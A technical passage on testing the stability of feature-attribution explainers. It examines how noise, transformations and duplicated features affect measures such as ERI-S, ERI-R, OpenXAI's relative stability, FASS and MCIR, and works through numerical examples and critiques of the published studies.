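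*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found such interactions in data attribution, a related field whose methods score the influence of training examples instead of features. Changing one setting altered how sensitive the results were to others, and the best settings differed between datasets and models. Testing every combination is rarely practical. A reasonable compromise is to run the main comparison with one set of values and repeat it with a few alternatives, varying the baseline and the background set first.

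### What to release

Other researchers need the following files to rerun a test:

- the trained weights, including any checkpoints in the test;
- the row numbers of each data split and the preprocessing constants;
- the original and transformed inputs;
- the baselines, background rows and random seeds;
- the raw attributions, before any normalisation;
- the code and the versions of all software.

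Seeds alone may not be enough to recreate the transformed inputs, because a different library version or processor can produce different random numbers from the same seed. Others need the raw attributions to try a different metric, but these can be large. The UCI HAR test set has 2,947 inputs with 561 features each, so storing 500 noisy attributions per input takes about 3.3 gigabytes for each explainer and seed. Releasing the attributions for a fixed subset of inputs would still let others check their own runs.

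Published studies already do parts of this. Yuan and colleagues share their code and name their versions of PyTorch, Python and R. Their hospital records are available only to approved researchers, and studies with such restrictions have to share row identifiers and preprocessing scripts instead of the data. Kim and colleagues share code and list the settings of all ten methods they compared, including the number of steps and the baseline. They also report computing gradients one image at a time to avoid losing numerical precision.

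Sengupta and colleagues link to an anonymous repository for their code, datasets and benchmark framework. The data files are particularly important for the EEG experiment, since the appendix refers to a sequence of brain states "used for simulation". Without these files, another team couldn't be sure it was explaining the same inputs.

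## Input perturbations

The simplest stability test holds the model, data and explainer constant, adds a small perturbation δ to the input x, and measures the distance between the original and new attributions. The protocol must specify which perturbations to use and whether to measure stability by the average or the largest distance.

### Specifying the noise

ERI-S uses Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ for every feature, which makes sense only if the features share a scale. If a bank records income in thousands of dollars and savings in dollars, σ = 1 typically changes income by about a thousand dollars and savings by about one dollar. In standardised data, σ = 0.1 means a tenth of each feature's standard deviation.

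The typical length of δ also grows with the number of features d, as σ√d, so σ = 0.05 gives a length of about 0.16 for 10 features and 1.18 for the 561 features of UCI HAR. Sengupta and colleagues define the noise through σ but also cap its average length. Under a fixed cap, each feature gets less noise as the number of features grows. They report CIFAR-10 separately from their other datasets because they don't consider drift in image spaces directly comparable with drift in tables or time series.

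Attribution drift depends on a perturbation's direction as well as its length, so a maximum length is not enough to define the test. Sengupta and colleagues prove that putting an entire perturbation of length ε into the feature to which the attribution is most sensitive can cause a drift of at least about ε times that sensitivity. Noise of the same length spread over hundreds of features may cause far less drift.

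Gaussian noise doesn't suit categorical features such as marital status. Ilaria Vascotto and colleagues, writing in the proceedings volume *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2025), compared two ways to perturb tables that mix numbers and categories. The first adds Gaussian noise (σ = 0.05 by default) to the standardised numbers and randomly replaces each category with another, with a default probability of 5%. This can create unrealistic records, such as a teenager with a doctorate.

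The second method moves each input a short way towards real data. It divides the validation data into clusters of about ten rows and picks the central row of a nearby cluster. By default, it moves numerical values about 5% of the way towards that row and gives each categorical value a 5% chance of switching to the row's value.

The second method gave higher robustness scores to explanations on Adult, an income-prediction dataset. Vascotto and colleagues list this as a property that any good robustness measure should have, so it can't also count as evidence for their method. In a more informative check, they trained three networks of different sizes on each dataset and tested whether explanations were less robust for inputs on which the networks disagreed. With their combined explainer, the second method separated these inputs better on five of the seven datasets where the networks disagreed.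 Random noise did clearly better on Adult, scoring 0.83 against 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some features also have valid ranges. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) studied models that detect attacks in network traffic from internet-connected devices. Of the 39 features, Tolay perturbed only nine continuous ones and left flags and counts unchanged. The noise scale was 1% of each feature's interquartile range, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. Tolay then clipped the results to the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, with a minimum of zero.

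Clipping changes the noise distribution, because a feature already at its lower limit of zero stays there half the time under symmetric noise. Clipping each feature to its range also doesn't keep related features consistent. The nine features include a minimum, an average and a maximum, and adding noise to each separately can push the average above the maximum.

### Average and worst-case measures

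ERI-S takes the average distance over random perturbations:

Δ_S(x) = average over δ ∼ N(0, σ²I) of d(E(x), E(x + δ))

The usual conversion, 1/(1 + Δ_S), turns this drift into the score. ERI-S rewards explainers that are steady on a typical draw and forgives rare large changes. Under max-sensitivity, a single bad perturbation within the radius r determines the result:

Max-sensitivity(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

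The local Lipschitz estimate divides each change by the size of the perturbation that caused it:

L(x) = max over 0 < ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

Dividing the change in attribution by the size of the perturbation favours attributions that change gradually. It penalises jumps heavily, because even a modest jump produces a large ratio when the perturbation that triggers it is tiny.

OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanations of tabular data, uses three relative measures. They compare x with nearby inputs z that the model assigns to the same class:

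Relative input stability = max over z of ‖(E(x) − E(z)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(x − z) / x‖, ε)

Relative representation stability = max over z of ‖(E(x) − E(z)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(h(x) − h(z)) / h(x)‖, ε)

Relative output stability = max over z of ‖(E(x) − E(z)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(f(x) − f(z)) / f(x)‖, ε)

The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, h(x) is the output of a hidden layer, f(x) is the predicted probability, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values mean greater stability. The first measure allows the attribution to change in proportion to the input, the second in proportion to the model's internal representation, and the third in proportion to its output. An explainer therefore does badly on the third when its attribution changes a lot but the prediction hardly changes.

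Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the relative measures unchanged, whereas max-sensitivity, the Lipschitz estimate and an unnormalised ERI-S drift all grow tenfold. The drawback of the relative measures is that small scores strongly affect them. A change in a feature's score from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100%, the same as a change from 3 to 6.

Two functions from earlier examples show how differently the measures behave. Both explainers return the plain gradient, and σ or the radius is 0.1:

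| Measure | f(x) = x² at x = 1 | f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ERI-S drift | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.2 | 1 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 2 | about 100 |
| Relative input stability | 1 | undefined |
| Relative output stability | 0.53 | undefined |

The second function has a corner at x = 1, where its gradient jumps from 1 to 0. Max-sensitivity is therefore 1, and the Lipschitz estimate divides this change by 0.01, the distance to the corner. The relative measures fail because their numerator divides by the gradient at x = 1.01, which is zero, and ε prevents division by zero only in the denominator.

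Testers can't try every perturbation, so they usually estimate the maximum from random draws, and the estimate can only be too low. If an attribution over 561 features responds to movement in only one direction, ten random perturbations of length r will typically find about 8% of the true maximum, and a thousand will find about 14%. A max-sensitivity score therefore tends to rise with the number of draws. A search for the worst perturbation would get closer to the maximum, but it would test resistance to an attacker. Sengupta and colleagues chose an average to measure stability under ordinary operating conditions.

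### The small-noise approximation

For small noise, the drift depends on how steeply the attribution changes around x. Let J be the Jacobian of the attribution, the matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ = ∂Eᵢ/∂xⱼ gives the rate at which feature i's score changes with feature j's value. If E is differentiable at x, then

E(x + δ) ≈ E(x) + Jδ

With Euclidean distance, the squared drift is approximately

‖Jδ‖² = Σᵢ (Σⱼ Jᵢⱼδⱼ)²

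Expanding the square gives products of the noise in different features, which average to zero because the noise is independent. The average of each δⱼ² is σ². This leaves

average of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖² ≈ σ² Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = σ²‖J‖_F²

where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. ERI-S averages the distance itself and not its square. For Gaussian noise, that average lies between about 0.8 and 1 times σ‖J‖_F.

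In the bank's model, 3 × income + 2 × savings, the plain gradient is (3, 2) for every applicant. Its Jacobian is zero, so it has no drift at any noise level and an ERI-S of 1. Gradient times input returns (3 × income, 2 × savings). Its Jacobian is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, so the average squared drift is (9 + 4)σ² = 13σ². With σ = 0.1, the average drift is about 0.32 and ERI-S is 0.76. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline has the same Jacobian and gets the same score.

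The plain gradient measures how strongly the model responds to each feature, which is the same for every applicant. Gradient times input measures how many points each feature contributed, so it varies between applicants: one with more income gets more points from it. This variation does not show that the plain gradient explains the model better.

The same holds for any method with completeness, as long as the baseline is fixed. If noise changes the output, the sum of the scores must change by the same amount, so with d features the Euclidean drift is at least |f(x + δ) − f(x)| / √d. The drift can be zero only if the output doesn't change. Similarly, Sengupta and colleagues prove that an explainer can't be stable at a point x where the model's output jumps if its attribution has to change at least in proportion to the output.

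The approximation also fails near corners. At x = 1.01 in the table above, the Jacobian of the gradient is zero, so the formula gives a drift of zero, but the actual average is 0.46 because nearly half the draws cross the corner. Networks with ReLU units, including the small networks for brain recordings and motion data in ERI-Bench, are made up of many linear pieces, so their plain gradient drifts only when noise moves the input from one piece to another.

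A decision tree's output changes in flat steps, so the formula doesn't apply to it either. Tolay explained tree-based models with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, at three noise levels, each double the one before. A random forest's normalised drift rose from 0.064 to 0.097 and then to 0.126. For a smooth explainer and small noise, the drift would have roughly doubled each time.

### Requiring the prediction to stay the same

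When noise changes the prediction, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "dog", it is reasonable for the attribution to change too. The prediction-invariance condition excludes such cases by keeping only perturbed inputs for which the model predicts the same class as for the original input. The definition of ERI-S does not include this condition.

Keeping the class the same is a weak requirement, since the model's confidence could still fall from 99% to 51%. It also doesn't work for a model that predicts a number, such as electricity demand, where the tester has to set a tolerance instead. Tolay required both the same class and a change of at most 0.05 in the predicted probability of an attack. When SHAP scores explain a probability, they add up to that probability minus a constant, so this limit also restricts how much their total can change, and some of the measured stability comes from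 the filter itself.

Tolay started from 100 base observations, half of them attacks, and generated ten candidate perturbations for each. For each model, up to five accepted candidates per observation entered the test:

| Model | Accepted pairs | Observations left | Overlap of top five features | Normalised drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 471 | 99 | 0.885 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 480 | 100 | 0.866 | 0.162 |
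| XGBoost | 463 | 98 | 0.783 | 0.189 |

Higher overlap and lower drift are better. The last two columns average over each observation's pairs first and then over observations, so that observations with more accepted pairs don't count for more.

The filter removed no observations for the decision tree, one for the random forest and two for XGBoost, all benign traffic. These are too few to affect the ranking by overlap. Even if XGBoost had scored a perfect 1 on both, its overlap would rise only to 0.787. The number of rejected candidates is harder to judge, because an observation that loses five of its ten candidates can still contribute the full five pairs.

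The choice of average matters more here. The decision tree has a lower median drift across pairs than the random forest, 0.037 against 0.045. Most of the tree's attributions barely moved, but some moved a lot, particularly for attacks, where its average drift was 0.279 compared with 0.046 for benign traffic. XGBoost's drift may be larger partly because TreeSHAP explains log-odds for XGBoost but normally explains probabilities for the other two models.

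The condition was far more costly in a study of image classifiers. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, introduced a benchmark of that name, FASS for short. They tested four explainers on four networks pretrained on ImageNet, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They applied five changes at one strength each and reported the share of images that kept their predicted class:

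| Change | Average retention | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 15° | 30.9% | 0.0–88.1% |
| Horizontal shift by 20 pixels | 0.1% | 0.0–0.6% |
| Brightness × 1.5 | 0.8% | 0.0–9.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.15 on a 0–1 pixel scale | 34.5% | 0.0–94.4% |
| JPEG compression at quality 40 | 1.0% | 0.0–11.7% |

Part of the loss comes from the set-up. The networks classified enlarged CIFAR-10 images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave each network a new final layer for 80 categories but did not fine-tune on the dataset, so the networks' predicted classes probably mean little.

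Even so, it is surprising that a 20-pixel shift would change nearly every prediction, and other figures in the paper conflict with the table. The paper reports an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet, but the upper ends of the table's ranges average only 41%. It also reports that the smallest retained set has 553 pairs, but a retention of 0.0% would leave at most 20 of ImageNet's 40,000 images.

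The FASS score averages three measures of similarity between the two attributions: their spatial structure, their ranking of all values and the overlap of their 100 highest values. A score of 1 means identical attributions:

| Explainer | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
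| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

GradientSHAP approximates SHAP using gradients, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the image. Grad-CAM ranked first in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse maps smooth out local changes, in which case its lead would come partly from their low resolution.

The size of the lead is less certain. The paper gives Grad-CAM's lowest score for any network on ImageNet as 0.790, which is inconsistent with an average of 0.722. The ranking component is also easy to misread, because the FASS formula rescales it so that 0.5 means no correlation. If Integrated Gradients' 0.603 on ImageNet is rescaled, it corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of only 0.21. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar have published their code and per-image scores, so others can check these figures.

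FASS criticises earlier benchmarks, including OpenXAI, for not enforcing prediction invariance, but OpenXAI's formulas already restrict the comparison to inputs with the same predicted class. FASS adds the retention rate next to each score, which readers need because the restriction can leave each model with a different test set. Suppose two models are tested on 50 easy images and 50 hard ones. Model A keeps its prediction on all 100, with an average drift of 0.1 on the easy images and 0.3 on the hard ones. Model B keeps its prediction only on the easy images, also with an average drift of 0.1. B's overall average of 0.1 looks better than A's 0.2, although B did no better on the easy images and changed its prediction on the hard ones.

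Comparing the models only on inputs that all of them retain solves this problem, and Elangovan and Ting restricted their X-rays in a similar way. But the shared set can become very small, and it over-represents inputs far from any decision boundary. A protocol can report the score on the shared set along with each model's own score and retention rate.

### Changes that should move the attribution

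For faint noise, a test asks for invariance, meaning that the attribution stays the same: E(τ(x)) = E(x). This is the wrong requirement when τ shifts or rotates an image. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right, the highlighted area should move with it. This property is called equivariance:

E(τ(x)) = τ(E(x))

Suppose a strip of five pixels has an object at the second pixel, and an explainer correctly highlights it, returning (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). After the image is shifted two pixels to the right, the correct attribution is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Comparing the two attributions directly gives a distance of 1.41 and an ERI score of 0.41, while an explainer that always highlights the middle pixel would get a perfect 1. If the tester shifts the original attribution by two pixels before comparing, the correct explainer has no drift and the middle-pixel explainer scores 0.41.

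Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe no such realignment in FASS. They acknowledge that rotations and shifts break the pixel-by-pixel match between the two maps, but they count the mismatch as instability. A 15° rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 26 pixels, enough to separate two otherwise identical sets of highlighted pixels. The mismatch probably affects Grad-CAM less than Integrated Gradients, because each cell of Grad-CAM's coarse map is 32 pixels wide.

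This weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Without LIME, the FASS score averaged 0.497 for rotations and shifts and 0.557 for brightness and noise, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar infer that tests with noise alone overestimate stability. They caution that the gap mainly compares rotation with noise, because so few images survived the other changes. But part of this gap would appear even if every attribution had rotated perfectly with its image.

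A shift pushes part of the image out of view and leaves an empty strip on the other side, so the comparison of realigned maps should cover only the area visible in both versions. Realigning a rotated map requires interpolation between pixels, which slightly blurs it. A Grad-CAM map with 32-pixel cells can't move by exactly 20 pixels, so some drift will remain after realignment even if the network recognises the object equally well in both places.

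Equivariance also applies outside images. If someone reorders the columns of a table and adjusts the model to match, each score should move with its column. If a sensor recording starts a second later, the scores for an event in it should also shift by a second. The protocol should therefore specify how each transformation would change the correct attribution, and apply that change before measuring drift.

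## Redundant features

ERI-R, the redundancy component of the Explanation Reliability Index, needs both a way to create redundancy and a target for the resulting attributions. If someone duplicates a temperature column in a table, an explainer could split the original score between the two columns, leave it all on one or give both the full score. The right result is less clear than when an image shifts by 20 pixels and the highlighted area should shift with it.

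### Creating a near-copy

Sengupta and colleagues turn feature j into a near-copy of feature i with the formula

xⱼ = αxᵢ + √(1 − α²) · Z

where Z is random noise with a mean of zero, independent of xᵢ. The redundancy level α runs from 0, where xⱼ is pure noise, to 1, where it is an exact copy.

In one of their proofs, they treat α as the correlation between the two features. The correlation is actually

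α · sd(xᵢ) / √(α² · var(xᵢ) + (1 − α²) · var(Z))

Between the two extremes, the correlation between xᵢ and its near-copy equals α only if xᵢ and Z have the same variance. The proof sets the variance of Z to 1 but does not specify the variance of xᵢ, which must also be 1. With α = 0.5, the correlation is 0.99 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10 and 0.06 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Standardising the data first avoids the problem.

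Even in standardised data, a high α leaves a lot of noise. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between the feature and its near-copy is √(2(1 − α)), which is 0.45 standard deviations at α = 0.9 and 0.14 at α = 0.99. ERI-R averages the drift over values of α spread evenly between a starting value α₀ and 1, but its definition does not specify α₀. The typical difference averages 0.67 standard deviations if α₀ is 0.5 and 0.30 if α₀ is 0.9, so two teams could follow the definition and run tests of very different severity.

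Highly correlated features aren't always redundant. A weather station's dry-bulb and wet-bulb thermometers give closely correlated readings, but the difference between them indicates humidity. If a model uses that difference, merging the two columns removes it.

### Overwriting, appending and merging

A tester can put the near-copy in place of an existing column, append it as a new column, or merge two columns that are already redundant. Each change has a different effect depending on whether the tester keeps the model or retrains it:

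| Change | Same model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a column | Runs as before, but the output can change because the old values are gone | Has to predict without the information in the old column |
| Appending a copy | Needs an extra input, and the tester must decide how the model uses it | Learns some division of weight between the copies |
| Merging two columns | Needs a rule for turning two inputs into one | Learns a single weight for the merged column |

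Retraining a model after duplicating a feature introduces a second source of change. Suppose a linear model gives temperature a weight of 4. After someone duplicates the temperature column, the weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (10, −6) all produce the same predictions, as long as the two columns hold the same values. A penalty on squared weights favours (2, 2), but without one the result can depend on the random initialisation. The test then measures variation between training runs as well as the effect of redundancy.

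Testers can avoid retraining by feeding the model a mixture, (1 − λ)x + λc, of the original feature x and its copy c. If the copy is exact, the mixture equals x, so λ does not affect the output. Integrated Gradients then assigns a fraction 1 − λ of the old score to the original and λ to the copy, if the baseline also contains the copy. With λ = 0.25, a score of 8 becomes 6 for the original and 2 for the copy. Because testers know how the weight is divided, they can more easily tell whether the explainer or the training caused a change.

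The online catalogue of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) includes a retraining-based test that Salih and colleagues introduced in 2022. The tester removes the most important feature, retrains the model, compares the ranks of the remaining features with their previous ranks, and repeats the process. According to the catalogue, a large change in ranks indicates that redundant features have replaced more informative ones and that the explainer is not robust. In 2024, Salih and colleagues proposed a ranking method, Modified Informative Position, intended to be more stable over these steps.

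A faithful explainer can do badly on this test. Suppose a model uses temperature in Celsius and wind speed but ignores a second column with the temperature in Fahrenheit. The tester removes Celsius, and the retrained model uses Fahrenheit instead. The explainer should now rank Fahrenheit above wind speed rather than below it, because the model now relies more on Fahrenheit than on wind speed.

### One attribution, several ERI-R scores

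Sengupta and colleagues define ERI-R in more than one way. The linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ shows how much these definitions differ. For this model, gradient times input returns (3x₁, x₂).

Under one definition, the tester overwrites a feature and compares the attributions before and after. At (2, 5), the attribution is (6, 5). Overwriting x₂ with an exact copy of x₁ changes the input to (2, 2) and the attribution to (6, 2), so the drift is 3 and ERI-R is 0.25. But the model's output also falls from 11 to 8 because x₂ contributes 3 less, and the attributions correctly reflect this. Since x₂ was not redundant before the tester overwrote it, the score reflects a large change in the input.

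The definition in the main text instead merges two features. It removes xⱼ, replaces xᵢ with xᵢ + αxᵢ, and compares the attribution of the merged input with the original attribution after deleting feature j's score. At (2, 2), the original attribution is (6, 2), which leaves 6 after the deletion. With α = 1, the merged input is 4. The definition doesn't specify which model receives this input, but if the weight stays at 3, the new attribution is 12, so the drift is 6 and ERI-R is 0.14.

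The merge also changes the output from 8 to 12, so the two models are not equivalent. With a fixed weight, this explainer's drift is α · |3x₁|. It is zero when the two features are unrelated and largest when they are exact copies, which is the reverse of what the redundancy axiom requires.

Refitting the model helps only partly. The merged column contains 2x₁, so a weight of 2 restores the output of 8 and gives an attribution of 8. The drift is still 2 because the merge deleted x₂'s attribution of 2. Adding the two original attributions gives 6 + 2 = 8. If the merged feature keeps its value of 2 and receives both weights, its attribution is also (3 + 1) × 2 = 8. The drift is then 0 and the score is 1.

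Two further versions appear in the proofs. One replaces both scores with a single value between them, such as their average. This rules out the sum, since 8 lies outside the range from 2 to 6. The other treats the merged pair as one player in the Shapley calculation and sets the removed feature's score to zero. With Euclidean distance and a baseline of zero, the same attribution at (2, 2) can therefore receive any of these scores:

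| Rule | Attributions compared | Drift | ERI-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite x₂ with x₁ | (6, 2) and (6, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Merge, weight stays at 3 | 6 and 12 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Merge, weight refitted to 2 | 6 and 8 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Average the two scores | (6, 2) and (4, 4) | 2.83 | 0.26 |
| Merge the pair into one Shapley player | (6, 2) and (8, 0) | 2.83 | 0.26 |
| Add the scores and the weights | 8 and 8 | 0 | 1 |

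A published ERI-R score is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to compute it. On CIFAR-10, Sengupta and colleagues report an ERI-R of 0.81 for Integrated Gradients, compared with an ERI-S of 0.99, and conclude that redundant spatial patterns can influence the method. But the linear example shows that merging features can lower the score of an explainer that describes the model exactly.

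They also prove that ERI-R approaches 1 as α approaches 1. The proof assumes that the explainer's attributions before and after the merge converge, which is almost the same as the theorem's conclusion, so it doesn't show that any particular explainer passes.

They also prove that computing ERI-R exactly is intractable in the worst case when the explainer returns exact Shapley values. The proof uses a distance that depends on only one feature's score and a merge that sets this score to zero. The drift then equals the size of that feature's Shapley value, so a fast method for ERI-R would also be a fast method for Shapley values. ERI-Bench avoids this problem by using DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

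### Choosing the target

These definitions reflect different views of how an explainer should credit redundant features. In the example at (2, 2), the two temperature columns contribute 8 points in total. An explainer could divide these points in any way that preserves the total, give each column 4, or give all 8 to one column.

Preserving the total suits someone who wants to know how much temperature mattered, because the answer doesn't depend on how many columns record it. Gradient times input passes in this example because its scores of 6 and 2 add up to 8. But the tester must know which columns belong together, which is easy for exact copies and harder at a correlation of 0.9. The sum can also hide large offsetting scores. With weights of 10 and −6, the two columns receive 20 and −12, which also add up to 8.

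The argument for an equal split is based on the Shapley value's symmetry rule, which gives the same credit to players who always add the same amount. Whether two copies of a feature add the same amount depends on how SHAP fills in missing features. Marginal sampling ignores the relationship between the columns, so the scores follow the model's weights. With background means of zero, the scores are 6 and 2. Under conditional sampling, the value of one column determines the value of the other, so whichever column comes first adds all 8 points and the other adds nothing. Each column therefore averages 4 points.

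Conditional sampling would also give each feature 4 if the model were 4x₁ and ignored x₂. This conflicts with another intuition behind the Shapley value, that a feature with no effect on the output should get no credit. An equal split also makes the ranking depend on the number of copies. If wind speed contributes 3 points, it ranks below two temperature columns with 4 points each but above three columns with 2.67 each.

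An equal split doesn't always preserve the total either. Suppose a model multiplies temperature by wind speed, which are independent and have background means of zero. If both equal 1 in the case being explained, each gets a Shapley value of ½. If the tester then duplicates the temperature column and uses conditional sampling, adding wind speed raises the expected output from 0 to 1 whenever at least one temperature column comes before it, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Wind speed's score rises to ⅔, and the temperature columns get ⅙ each, so temperature's total falls from ½ to ⅓.

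Crediting only one of two redundant columns shortens the explanation and is faithful when the model ignores the other column. When the model uses both, the choice of which one to credit is arbitrary.

Sengupta and colleagues switch between two requirements in their proofs: that identical features get equal scores, and that a feature's score shrinks when it is duplicated. They show that DeepLIFT fails the redundancy axiom because it gives two identical features unequal scores in a linear model with unequal weights. These scores match the weights, so DeepLIFT fails for being faithful to the model. They also show that mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, fails because both copies keep their full score, even though the two scores are equal. Permutation importance passes in an example because copies get nearly equal scores, but fails in a later proof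 because those scores don't shrink.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *MCIR*, published eight months after the ERI paper. They write that different Shapley formulations can validly credit correlated features differently because they measure different things, and that this is not a universal failure of Shapley values. By that reasoning, a benchmark should specify its target before counting a particular division of credit as a failure.

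### An impossibility result for rankings

Choosing a target is harder when a test covers several equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another when the model's attribution does, a stable ranking doesn't depend on which of the models the tester explains, and a complete ranking decides every pair. The proof assumes that the class of models includes some that rank two collinear features in opposite orders. The theorem has a machine-checked proof in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics.

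The models 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ make identical predictions if x₁ always equals x₂. At (2, 2), gradient times input returns (6, 2) for the first model and (2, 6) for the second. A faithful ranking must put x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. Leaving the two features unordered would resolve the conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

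*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends giving up completeness and accepting ties. Its method, Dash, averages the attributions over the models, which gives (4, 4) in this example. This supports an equal split when explaining the whole collection of models. The support is weaker for a single deployed model, since neither model in the example weights the two features equally. The theorem also doesn't rule out a good redundancy test for one fixed model. It concerns rankings of individual columns, and the combined score for temperature is 8 under both models.

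### SHAP and the background set

Sengupta and colleagues use a lemma to argue that SHAP handles redundancy badly. Their model is f = xᵢxⱼ, where xⱼ is a near-copy of xᵢ. According to the lemma, the gap between the two features' SHAP values need not disappear as α approaches 1.

With two features, the Shapley value averages over two orders, and the gap reduces to the difference between what each feature contributes on its own. If only xᵢ is present, the average output over the background set is xᵢ · mean(Xⱼ), where Xⱼ stands for the background values of feature j. The same calculation for xⱼ gives

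φᵢ − φⱼ = xᵢ · mean(Xⱼ) − xⱼ · mean(Xᵢ)

For an exact copy, xⱼ = xᵢ, so the gap is xᵢ · (mean(Xⱼ) − mean(Xᵢ)). The gap is zero only if xᵢ is zero or the background means are equal.

For example, suppose both inputs are 2 and the background columns are independent, with means of 1 and 3. The SHAP values are then 2.5 and −1.5, a gap of 4. The features are redundant in the explained input, but SHAP compares that input with background data in which the columns are not copies of each other.

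If the tester also applies the redundancy formula to the background rows, the mean of Xⱼ becomes α · mean(Xᵢ). The gap is then −√(1 − α²) · z · mean(Xᵢ), where z is the noise in the explained input's near-copy. The gap approaches 0 as α approaches 1. For exact copies with a background mean and variance of 1, both SHAP values are 1.

The lemma is therefore correct for its set-up, but the asymmetry comes from a mismatch between the input and the background. Sengupta and colleagues state that the asymmetry depends on unequal background means, which they consider common in practice. A protocol could reasonably test such a mismatch, but should label the test accordingly. Holding the background set fixed makes sense when the transformation adds noise to one input. But redundancy is a property of the whole dataset, so if a table lists temperature twice, its background rows will too.

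Sengupta and colleagues argue that exact Shapley values generally fail the redundancy axiom, including those based on conditional sampling. They assert that suitable examples exist but don't work one out, and their product model is not one. If both features follow a standardised joint normal distribution with correlation α, the gap under conditional sampling is α(xᵢ² − xⱼ²), which goes to zero as the two values converge.

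### MCIR and the disappearance of both copies

The Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio (MCIR), developed by the same research group, credits a feature only for information that related features don't already provide. For each feature i, the method selects a neighbourhood of strongly related features. It then calculates two quantities:

- U, the information that feature i provides about the model's output when the neighbours' values are already known;
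- J, the information that feature i and its neighbours provide together.

The ERI paper defines MCIR as U/(U + J) and states that it approaches 1 when a feature provides information its neighbours lack, but it can't exceed ½ because U is part of J. In the October paper, Sengupta and colleagues use 2U/(U + J), which ranges from 0 to 1. An earlier version of MCIR, in *Balancing Explainability-Accuracy of Complex Models* (2023), conditions each feature on all the others and also has an upper limit of ½.

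The proof that MCIR satisfies the ERI axioms uses another formula, which conditions on all other features and divides U by the sum of every feature's U plus a small constant to prevent division by zero.

Suppose a model's output simply repeats a yes/no feature x₁, where both values are equally likely. A second feature, x₂, agrees with x₁ some of the time, and the model ignores it. The output contains one bit of information, so J is 1. If x₂ agrees with x₁ 90% of the time, x₁ still provides 0.47 bits after x₂ is known. The three formulas give x₁ these scores:

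| Agreement between x₁ and x₂ | ERI definition | ERI proof | October definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated) | 0.50 | almost 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.32 | almost 1 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.07 | almost 1 | 0.15 |
| 100% (exact copy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model uses only x₁, but the score of x₁ falls to zero as x₂ becomes a better copy of it. The score of x₂ is always zero because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known. When x₂ is an exact copy, both features therefore score zero, even though x₁ completely determines the output. A feature with a tiny but unique contribution would rank above them.

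Sengupta and colleagues treat zero for every copy as the correct result under their redundancy axiom. Zero is a sensible answer to what would be lost by dropping one column, because the other can replace it, but it is misleading about whether temperature matters, since dropping both columns would remove all the temperature information. MCIR neither preserves the total credit nor gives it to one copy, and it satisfies an equal split only because every copy receives zero.

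The outcome also depends on the neighbourhoods. If x₂ has x₁ as a neighbour but x₁ has none, x₁ keeps its full score and x₂ gets zero. In the October paper, Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that statistical dependence alone can't identify which of two exact copies is the "original". That would require an outside ordering or a rule that treats the two features differently.

In ERI-Bench, MCIR's drift is zero by construction. Sengupta and colleagues also compare explainers as α rises from 0 to 1. They write in the main text that MCIR's redundancy drift stays near zero at every α, but in the appendix they write that MCIR follows the line 1 − α exactly, which would put it at 0.5 when α is 0.5. These descriptions are compatible only if one refers to the drift and the other to the score of the copied feature. They also present the line as a visual reference that ERI-R doesn't require in the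 main text, but as the theoretically correct path in the appendix.

In the more modest October results, Sengupta and colleagues report that MCIR's advantage is clearest when they inject near-duplicate features, and that comparisons on real data are mixed.

### The duplicated sensor

To test redundancy outside the synthetic formula, Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one axis of a motion sensor in a dataset similar to UCI HAR. They report a score for the original axis, a score for the duplicate and a third figure called R_dup. HSIC, like mutual information, measures the statistical dependence between a feature and the output:

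| Explainer | Original | Duplicate | R_dup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Mutual information | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| HSIC | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

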